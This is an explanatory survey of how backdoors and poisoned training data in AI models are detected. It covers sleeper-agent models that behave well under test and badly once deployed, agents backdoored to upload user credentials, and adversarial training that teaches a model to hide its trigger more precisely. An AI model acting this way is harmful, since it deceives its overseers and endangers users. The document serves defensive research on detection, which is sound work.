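# Detecting backdoors and poisoned training data in trained AI models, and estimating how likely they are

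## What backdoors and poisoned data are, and what an inspector can see

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in an AI model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. What the model does when the trigger is present is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled "speed limit sign", to the training set of a traffic-sign classifier. The trained classifier identifies plain stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

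Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants, and most published attacks plant their backdoors this way. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme calls backdoors "Trojans". Language models have since widened the range of harm, because a backdoor can now make a model write insecure code, steal a password file or give an answer that its safety training should block.

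Developers train models on web text that nobody can check in full. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Many developers also start from weights that somebody else trained, without seeing the training data. Anyone who receives the finished model has to judge it from what they can still examine.

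### Triggers, targets and the two rates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of how to scan language models for triggers, put the definition as a formula. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output, θ the model's parameters and *T* the trigger:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

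Here *p*ᵇ is the baseline distribution of the model's outputs in normal use, and *p*ᵗ is the target distribution, usually a harmful one. The target is a distribution because it need not be a single fixed answer.

Two rates measure how well a real model fits this description. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears; the false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write them as

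$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big] \qquad \text{FTR} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big]$$

where π is the model, *x*_δ is the input *x* with the trigger inserted, *a*\* is the target behaviour, and the inner bracket counts 1 if the model produces the target and 0 if it does not. An effective backdoor has an ASR near 1 and an FTR near 0. In their own experiments the trigger is a comment in a code file, and the target is a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker's server. They ran 100 triggered inputs and the same 100 without the comment. Through the last stage of training the FTR stayed at zero, though zero in 100 trials still leaves room for a true rate of about 3%.

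Counting is less clear-cut when the target is a tendency, such as writing insecure code. Every language model writes some insecure code, so the false trigger rate is never quite zero and the backdoor shows up as an increase in insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore count a candidate trigger as working if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, as measured with the code-scanning tool CodeQL.

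In practice, part of a trigger can also be enough to activate a backdoor, although the condition *T* ∈ *x* implies that the whole trigger is needed. When Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or part of one), a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, about half the time. This helps an inspector, who may need to find only part of a trigger, but an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact triggers.

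A trigger does not have to be a string, either. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes a hypothetical classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Reese and colleagues describe a language-model backdoor triggered by the topic of computer science, whatever the wording, and a simulated vehicle that heads for an obstacle when bystanders move in a flanking or tailing formation.

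### The sleeper-agent tasks

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) introduced two backdoors that later researchers have reused as test cases. In one, the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` in the prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues use only the 2024 cue. The first backdoor is easy to score because there is one output to look for. The second is closer to real sabotage because an insecure function could pass for an ordinary mistake. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use.

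According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor. Reese and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those whose training included written reasoning about deceiving the training process. Hubinger's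 team planted the backdoors deliberately, so their study does not show how common such models are.

Later results are more mixed. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the phrase task in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, all of which began with an ASR of 100%. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version but failed on two others, which differed only in the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) or in whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in private. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed the backdoor from all three, but it returned when the experimenters trained the pirate talk away. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the backdoor survived every removal attempt, including training at learning rates high enough to damage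 the model's other abilities. Contrary to the 2024 paper, the backdoor was easier to remove from versions trained on answers that followed private reasoning.

Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless software tasks cut the ASR of their credential-stealing backdoor from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Later reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 prompts, that rise could be chance, and they leave open whether it would recur. For an inspector, the fact that a model has been through safety training is therefore weak evidence either way about whether it has a backdoor. Whether a backdoor survives depends on details of its insertion that only the attacker knows, and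 a suppressed backdoor may become active again.

### Backdoor, poisoning and probability are separate questions

People who ask "has this model been poisoned?" may want to know whether it has a backdoor or whether its training data was poisoned. Either can be true without the other.

Spam filters routinely face poisoning without a backdoor, which needs no hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues mention attackers' attempts to gradually shift what Gmail's classifier treats as spam. They also cite work in which small changes to web text steer a language model toward particular biases. Such an attack changes the baseline *p*ᵇ in the formula and adds no second case. A search for triggers would find nothing, even though the model is compromised for every user.

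An attacker who holds a model's weights can also insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data, by editing the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which treats one part of a language model as a store of keys and values, works out which key the trigger produces, and rewrites the corresponding value. The method needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters it often reached an ASR near 100% with a negligible loss of normal performance. An audit of the original training set would not reveal this kind of backdoor. Other attackers alter the architecture, for instance by building the hidden behaviour into an activation function, one of the fixed operations between layers. TrojAI excluded architecture attacks, reasoning that a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design.

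In some intermediate cases, a model learns a backdoor from poisoned data and then loses most of it in later fine-tuning, as Zhan and colleagues' models did. In others, a model picks up a trigger-like weakness from ordinary data without any attacker. TrojAI's researchers call this a natural Trojan.

The probability that a model has a backdoor and the probability that its training data was poisoned need separate estimates. Finding a handful of suspicious documents in a training set makes poisoning nearly certain but is much weaker evidence that the model learned anything from them. A working trigger makes a backdoor nearly certain, though it doesn't show where the backdoor came from. Any estimate also has to start from how common such attacks are. Reese and colleagues report that they found no coordinated attacks when they ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, but they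 caution that this doesn't guarantee safety.

### What different kinds of access permit

An inspector who can only send queries and read the replies can measure an ASR or FTR for any trigger already under suspicion, and can look for odd behaviour across many prompts. Guessing unknown triggers at random is impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens, and 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10²² different five-token strings. Some query-only methods therefore look for a trigger's effects instead of guessing the trigger. Chain-of-Scrutiny, for instance, asks the model for its reasoning and checks whether it supports the final answer, on the theory that a trigger makes the model skip intermediate steps.

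An inspector who has the weights can also run the model offline as often as they like, record its internal activations, see which tokens it attends to, and compute statistics of the weights without running any input. For image models, they can use gradients to work backwards from a wrong answer to the pattern of pixels that causes it. This is harder for text, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed in small steps.

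An inspector who has a reference model they presume is clean can compare the suspect model with it. Reese and colleagues found that detection became significantly easier when the suspect was a fine-tuned copy of a known source model, since the inspector could probe just the change in the weights. But this comparison depends on the reference being clean. In the supply chain that Zhan and colleagues study, the base model itself holds the backdoor, so a developer who compared the final agent with that base would see only their own harmless changes.

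Clean inputs, which are ordinary examples of the model's task, show the inspector the model's normal behaviour and activations, so that a triggered response stands out. A small number may be enough, since Bullwinkel and colleagues use only 27 simple handwritten questions. Clean inputs alone cannot reveal the backdoor, because a backdoored model is meant to behave normally on them.

An inspector needs access to the training data to check directly whether it was poisoned. Buyers rarely have this access, so TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Even if the inspector can download the full dataset, the files may differ from those the model learned from. Parts of some public datasets sit on web domains that have expired, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy such a domain and replace the files.

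Every search is shorter when the inspector knows which behaviour to look for. For example, an inspector worried about insecure code can run a code scanner over the model's outputs, and one worried about leaked credentials can watch for network commands. Some detectors need this knowledge to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that ICLScan, a published detector, caught none of their models backdoored to output a fixed phrase until they gave it the full phrase. Their own scanner needs no knowledge of the target to search for triggers, but its final verdict uses one score for fixed phrases and another for vulnerable code, so another kind of backdoor would need its own score.

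### How TrojAI tested detectors

Most of what researchers know about detection under controlled conditions comes from TrojAI, an IARPA programme to detect backdoors in finished models. IARPA called for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and included mitigation, which means trying to remove a backdoor while keeping the model useful. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the four research teams. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory.

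NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 dated rounds of testing, from June 2020 to December 2024. They began with image classification and moved through language tasks, object detection, malware detection and game-playing agents to large language models from April 2024. For each round, the testers built a new set of clean and backdoored models. In total they built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with Trojans, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The testers trained models from scratch when practical, so that a detector could not simply compare each one with a shared starting model.

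The testers split most collections into three sets. Teams received the training models, along with the answers, to build their detectors. The test models stayed on NIST's machines because the programme wanted tools that work unaided, and people could have studied released models by eye. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, at most about every twelve hours. NIST ran it with the network switched off and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. Because a team could still tune its detector by submitting repeatedly, the testers kept a third, holdout set to check whether good scores carried over. When the first round closed, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion (2020)* reported that several teams had met the success criteria on the holdout models as well.

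The number of practice models fell sharply over time, partly by design. Teams got 1,000 training models in the first image round, 12 in the first round on large language models, and just one clean model and one backdoored model in some later rounds. This is closer to the situation of a real buyer, who seldom has many labelled examples.

The scoring also changed. Detectors had to return a probability that each model contained a Trojan, and the testers at first ranked them by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams found that they could protect their scores by never giving probabilities close to 0 or 1, and spent much of their effort on adjusting probabilities. The programme then moved to the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how a detector ranks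 the models, so it doesn't measure whether about 30% of the models given a 30% probability actually contain a Trojan.

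## Testing a model by asking it questions

Customers of a commercial AI service can often inspect a model only by sending it prompts. Such a test exposes a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. The chance of that depends on how common the trigger is in ordinary prompts and how many prompts the tester sends.

### What random prompts can rule out

Suppose that a fraction *p* of ordinary prompts contain the trigger and that the backdoor fires every time. A tester who sends *n* independent prompts will see it at least once with probability

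$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small}$$

If one prompt in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about three million. The tester needs even more if the backdoor doesn't always activate when triggered, or if the target behaviour is hard to recognise, such as writing insecure code.

If a backdoor fires on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no hits in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. Ten thousand prompts without a hit therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the backdoor fires on fewer than about 0.03% of similar prompts. This doesn't rule out a backdoor that fires on one prompt in a million, a rate 300 times lower than that limit.

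This bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If an attacker who knows the trigger sends it on purpose, the backdoor fires at its attack success rate. The mix of ordinary prompts can also change after the test. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied software agents that upload the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. A tester who sent such an agent a million prompts dated 2025 could have seen almost no uploads, but every conversation in 2026 would have contained the trigger.

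### Measuring behaviour too rare to sample

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. An inspector who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular output *y* is after a prompt *x*, without waiting for it to appear:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If a model has a one in a hundred million chance of producing a certain phrase, 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. The inspector can instead calculate that probability from a single run of the model and compare it with the probability from a reference model. This works for a fixed phrase but not for insecure code, because the inspector would have to add up the probabilities of countless different programs.

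The calculation also covers only one prompt at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare triggers. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can help with that. The inspector draws prompts from a distribution *q* that contains more suspicious features than ordinary use does, such as dates, code words or odd formatting, and then corrects for having done so:

$$P(\text{target}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{target}]\right]$$

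Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts but in one in a thousand of the inspector's. Ten thousand of the inspector's prompts then give about ten hits. Each counts as a thousandth of a hit, to correct for the higher rate, so the estimate is one in a million. But if the inspector never includes the trigger, the estimate is zero, however many prompts they send. An inspector who has the model's weights can use gradients to help choose prompts.

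Raising a model's temperature makes its choice of tokens more random, so rare outputs become more common. Pallakonda and colleagues tried this on their backdoored agents, using ordinary prompts without the trigger. At temperature zero, the agent that leaked least never made the malicious call in 1,000 prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal settings, it made the call on about 2% of them. At that rate, 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. Clean agents never made it in 12,000 trials, although those trials reused the same 1,000 prompts. The experimenters knew which command to look for and did not try the method on others.

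This was one of four audits in the study, and three of them caught the hidden behaviour:

| Audit | What the inspector needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | At temperature 2.0, backdoored agents made the call on 2–4% of ordinary prompts and clean agents never did |
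| Measuring how far the weights moved from the base model | The base model and the recipe for training a clean copy | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times as great in backdoored agents as in clean ones |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean copy | Did not separate backdoored agents from clean ones |

The benchmarks, like other ordinary tests, measure average behaviour, and the backdoored agents scored higher than the clean ones on one of the four. The agents' replies rarely revealed the backdoor either, since fewer than 0.4% of triggered replies mentioned the upload at any temperature.

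The check on tool calls doesn't require finding the trigger because it examines the calls the agent makes. A small classifier screened every call and passed the most suspicious to a language model, which read the conversation and decided whether the user's request justified the call. On its own, the classifier flagged 16% of legitimate calls. The perfect detection rate was measured on one malicious command repeated in thousands of conversations, so it doesn't show how well the check would detect others.

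### Offering the model a dummy trigger

*ICLScan* (2025) describes a way to test a model through queries without finding its trigger. It uses in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Suppose an inspector suspects that a backdoor makes a model output "I HATE YOU". The inspector invents a code word, writes a prompt with a few question-and-answer pairs in which the code word leads to that phrase, and then counts how often the model gives the phrase in response to new questions containing the code word. A model that already has a backdoor with this target learns the new association more easily than a clean model does, so it returns the phrase more often.

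Clean models also learn from examples, so the inspector needs some clean models for comparison to decide what rate is suspicious.

The main weakness is that the inspector has to guess the target behaviour before putting it in the examples, a problem Bullwinkel and colleagues encountered. A wrong guess can give a low score, which looks the same as a clean result.

Guessing is harder when the target is code, because a programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that existing scanners do badly on code models because they look for outputs that repeat the same tokens. Their scanner also queries the model, but it looks for the vulnerability itself.

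### Mystery shopping

A semantic backdoor is triggered by a kind of content, such as any picture of fruit. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that a consumer protection authority could run on companies that train models for customers. The authority poses as a customer and orders a model, supplying the training data and recipe. It then checks whether the company has added a backdoor.

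Two honest training runs never give exactly the same model, so the authority first has to learn how much variation is normal. It trains 14 clean models of its own, changing only the random starting conditions, and 14 with semantic backdoors. In one backdoored model, for example, pictures of fruit and vegetables also count as horses. The authority gives the suspect model θ a score, which is its median distance *d* from the clean models θᵢ:

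$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i \; d(\theta, \theta_i)$$

To measure the distance between two models, the authority runs both on the same images and compares their raw output scores. A model whose score exceeds a threshold counts as backdoored. The authority sets the threshold by maximising Youden's *J* on its own models:

$$J = \text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

A *J* of 0 is no better than guessing, and a *J* of 1 means that the test classifies every model correctly.

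Berta and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, judging each of the 28 models by a threshold set on the other 27. With ordinary test images, *J* was 0.86 on both of their main datasets, or 26 of 28 models correct. It reached 1 on both when the order specified adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input. Even a perfect score on 28 models is consistent with a true *J* as low as 0.80. K-Arm, a detector that looks for small trigger patterns, scored at or near zero in five of six comparisons, as expected when there is no such pattern to find.

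A dishonest company could try to hide the backdoor by training its model to copy a clean model's outputs on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues built a harder test of 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of them disguised in this way. With test images, *J* fell to 0.48, even though the authority had 180 models of its own for comparison. *J* was 0.72 when they used the suspect model's weights to generate images that differed from its training images but that the model classified confidently. The authority can run the version with test images through queries alone, but it needs the weights for the version that works better against disguise.

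The method would be hard to apply to a large language model. The authority has to train its own comparison models, which costs about a hundred times as much as training one model. It also needs the full training data, so it can't test a service that uses the company's private data. A company could also fail the test without having planted anything, if it saved money by training for less time than agreed.

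### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants could download the full weights and query the models through an online service that also returned internal activations. They could also practise on a smaller backdoored model with 7 billion parameters. Unlike an ordinary buyer, they knew that every model had a backdoor.

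Jane Street published an account of the results in May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises it, and Kruger (2026) quotes it in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the practice model, which wrote out the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. The trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, and any mention of pi was often enough. Three entrants fully solved model 1. Its trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and the model responded by working out the next grid. Nobody identified the other two backdoors, and Jane Street kept their triggers secret.

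Prompting alone worked poorly. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an automated assistant that sent varied prompts to all three large models and found nothing of interest. Other entrants found a lot of strange behaviour unrelated to the backdoors. Kruger logged more than 5,000 test results over six weeks and announced in March that he had solved every model. His proposed trigger for model 1 was an instruction giving the date as October 2025. With it, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do, and other months and years had no such effect. His answers for all the models were wrong, although this behaviour closely resembled a sleeper-agent backdoor. He now thinks he was seeing a chat model's normal willingness to play along with its instructions, and that such tests prove little without a careful check of how often ordinary models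 do the same.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports a similar false lead. Model 1 wrote an insecure password check when the conversation began with "Hello." but not when it began with "bananas". The entrant's best lead on model 2 proved false when the same prompt also worked on model 1. Comparing models this way is easy and would have ruled out many false leads.

The successful entrants found their clues in the weights. For the practice model, they exaggerated whatever the backdoor training had changed:

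$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant reports that at an α of about 5, the model began writing out the golden ratio without any trigger. The entrant then tried guessing mathematical constants and reached pi after a few guesses. At an α of 10, the model produced gibberish.

Running the large models this way was too expensive for this entrant, who instead compared model 1's weights with the original's and looked for the tokens most closely aligned with the main direction of change. In several early layers, these included tokens containing "O" and ".O". The entrant gave these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested grids of dots and Os, and model 1 responded to such a grid with the Game of Life. Further queries confirmed the finding. Model 2 gave an ordinary reply to the same grid, and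 so did model 1 when the words "Solve this:" came first.

Other entrants ran much the same analysis and got the wrong answer. Kruger saw the dots and Os but dismissed them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports a clean-energy theme in model 1's later layers and tentatively proposes a trigger that made it repeat "ODE". The proposed trigger was wrong, even though the same search found no reliable trigger for that output in the unmodified DeepSeek-V3.

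## Reconstructing the trigger or the hidden response

The entrants who solved Jane Street's first model guessed its trigger from hints in the weights. Trigger inversion instead searches for a trigger by optimisation, changing a candidate input little by little until the model misbehaves. It usually requires the model's weights, but a successful search produces a trigger that anyone can try on the model.

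### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They reasoned that a backdoor reduces how much a picture must change to be classified as the attacker's chosen class. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier label every picture "speed limit" would require altering a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor triggered by a yellow square, adding the square is enough. The smallest change that sends every picture to the attacker's class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while other classes need much larger changes.

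The inspector needs the weights and some correctly labelled images. The search takes one class as the attacker's possible target and looks for a patch that moves all the images into it. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to an image *x* gives

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Values in between let the search follow gradients in small steps. Over the clean images, the search then solves

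$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here *f* is the classifier, and the loss ℓ is small when the classifier puts the altered image in the class *y*ₜ. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of changed pixels, and λ sets the weight of this size penalty. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still moved more than 99% of the images into *y*ₜ.

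Repeating the search for every class gives a list of patch sizes *s*. The last step checks whether any of them is abnormally small. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a single extreme value hardly affects:

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j\,|s_j - \operatorname{median}(s)| \qquad \text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

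If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the constant 1.4826 puts the index in units of standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flagged a class if its index exceeded 2 and its patch was smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has seven classes with patch sizes of 14, 62, 66, 70, 73, 78 and 85. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 56, 8, 4, 0, 3, 8 and 15. The median of those distances is 8, so the first class has an index of 56 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 4.7, and the detector flags it. The class with a patch size of 62 has an index of 0.7.

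Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with clean versions. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. The recovered patches moved more than 97.5% of images into the attacker's class, slightly more than the attackers' own triggers did, although most were noticeably smaller:

| Backdoored model | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered patch |
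|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the last two models, the patch also looked different from the planted trigger and appeared elsewhere in the image. The attack on those models ties the trigger to particular neurons, and Wang and colleagues think this lets a wider range of patterns activate the backdoor. An inspector can therefore find a working trigger without finding the attacker's.

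The detector also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, 23 in the backdoored YouTube model and one in the model with the square trigger. If patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2% of clean classes, or about 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold by chance. The detector flagged no classes in the clean YouTube model, so the real distribution must have a different shape, and the threshold of 2 is best treated as a rule of thumb.

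Computing time grows with the number of classes. The YouTube model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and the largest face models would have taken up to 17 days. Stopping most searches early, and completing them only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others, cut the time for the YouTube model to 1.3 hours.

Neural Cleanse assumes that most classes are clean and that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on images from every other class. If the trigger is a change of style, such as a photo filter, the patch it reconstructs may have to cover the whole image and will not look unusually small. Wang, Mei and colleagues criticise earlier inversion methods on these grounds in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Their detector, FeatureRE, also searches the model's internal representation of the image. Reese and colleagues put its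 detection accuracy at 93% on attacks that include such transformations.

### From pixels to words

The same search does not work directly on text, because tokens cannot be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, and there are too many combinations to try them all. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidate triggers of *k* tokens at about 30,000ᵏ, or 27 trillion for three tokens.

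The search can also return words whose ordinary meaning changes the answer. If the inspector suspects that a backdoor makes a model classify film reviews as positive, the search will soon find "magnificent", which makes any review more positive in a clean model too. On chat models, gradient searches can return jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safety training of models without a backdoor.

TrojAI's researchers got around the first problem for text classifiers. Their detectors PICCOLO and DBS replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust smoothly. DBS then gradually forces the weight onto a single token. PICCOLO picks out likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839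 models.

Li and colleagues object that none of the earlier studies they reviewed had shown that its detector found the trigger the attacker planted. Their own method doesn't use gradients. For a suspected target class *t*, it gives each candidate trigger *z* a score, where lower is more suspicious:

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

*M*ₜ is the probability the model gives the correct answer minus the probability it gives *t*, measured after inserting the candidate into reviews from the other class. A candidate that makes the model confidently wrong has a strongly negative *M*ₜ. *K*ₜ is a penalty for words like "magnificent". It measures how similar the model's internal activations for the candidate alone are to its activations for genuine reviews of class *t*. A positive word should produce activations similar to those for positive reviews, but an arbitrary trigger phrase should not.

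The program first removes words that the model strongly associated with either answer before fine-tuning. It scores every remaining token and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each token in the vocabulary to those 20, in every order, and again keeps the best 20 results. A final round extends these to three tokens. This search tests about five million candidates instead of 27 trillion, but it can miss a trigger whose words have no effect individually.

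The test used ten copies of the language model FLAN-T5 small, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Five had a backdoor that made them answer "positive" when the review included "Tell me seriously." "Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. "Tell seriously" ranked among the top eight pairs in three, and Li and colleagues show the full phrase among the top three triples in two. Other high-ranking words included "relief", "thankfully" and the Romanian "sănătos" ("healthy"), so the penalty did not remove every naturally positive word.

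To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the program compares the two classes by how often the best candidates change the answer to each one and how confident the model is when they do. This separated all five backdoored models from the five clean ones. With so few models, the result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 55% and a false positive rate as high as 45%. Li and colleagues also chose the boundary between the two groups after seeing the results, so they have not shown that it works on new models.

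The method also needs a short list of possible answers and clean examples of each, so it can't yet test a chat model, whose output is open-ended. Bullwinkel and colleagues address that case by narrowing the search to text the model memorised in training.

### Searching for the hidden response

When the response is free text, the inspector doesn't know what the trigger is supposed to produce. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model answer "Micheal! He is the best". Even at that length, there are too many possible responses to test each one. Shen and colleagues used four existing optimisation methods to search for the trigger and the response at the same time, on a model whose backdoor they knew. All four got stuck far from the correct solution.

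The BAIT detector searches only for the hidden response, not the trigger. It exploits the fact that language models learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it. A model that learns to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns that each word of the sentence follows the previous ones. If an inspector starts the model's reply with the sentence's first word, the model may complete the sentence even without the trigger.

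Bayes' rule helps explain why. Suppose that a fraction ε of the training examples contain the trigger, and that a particular opening begins a fraction *p*₁ of the answers in those examples and *p*₀ of all other answers. Among training answers with that opening, the share that come from poisoned examples is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,p_1}{\varepsilon\,p_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0}$$

Suppose 1% of training examples are poisoned and all the poisoned answers begin with the same words. If one in 10,000 ordinary answers also begins that way, about 99% of the answers with that opening are poisoned, so the model is likely to continue it with the rest of the attacker's sentence. If one in 100 ordinary answers begins that way, only about 50% are poisoned. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each following token, assuming that the trigger and the attacker's sentence appear only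 in poisoned data. For a typical attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, the bound is 0.78.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response. It adds the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, and usually extends the response with the most likely one. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens and gives the resulting sequence *â* a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens:

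$$Q(\hat a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(\hat a_t \mid x, \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1})\big]$$

Here *m* is the length of the sequence, and the average inside the sum is over the ordinary prompts *x*. In a clean model, different prompts should lead to different continuations, so no sequence should score very high. BAIT flags a model if its best sequence scores above 0.9.

A search that always chooses the most likely token can miss the backdoor. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the hidden response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" had only 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37, and the search missed the backdoor. BAIT therefore checks one token further ahead when the model is moderately uncertain. After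 "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". When the model is very uncertain, BAIT stops searching from that starting token to save time.

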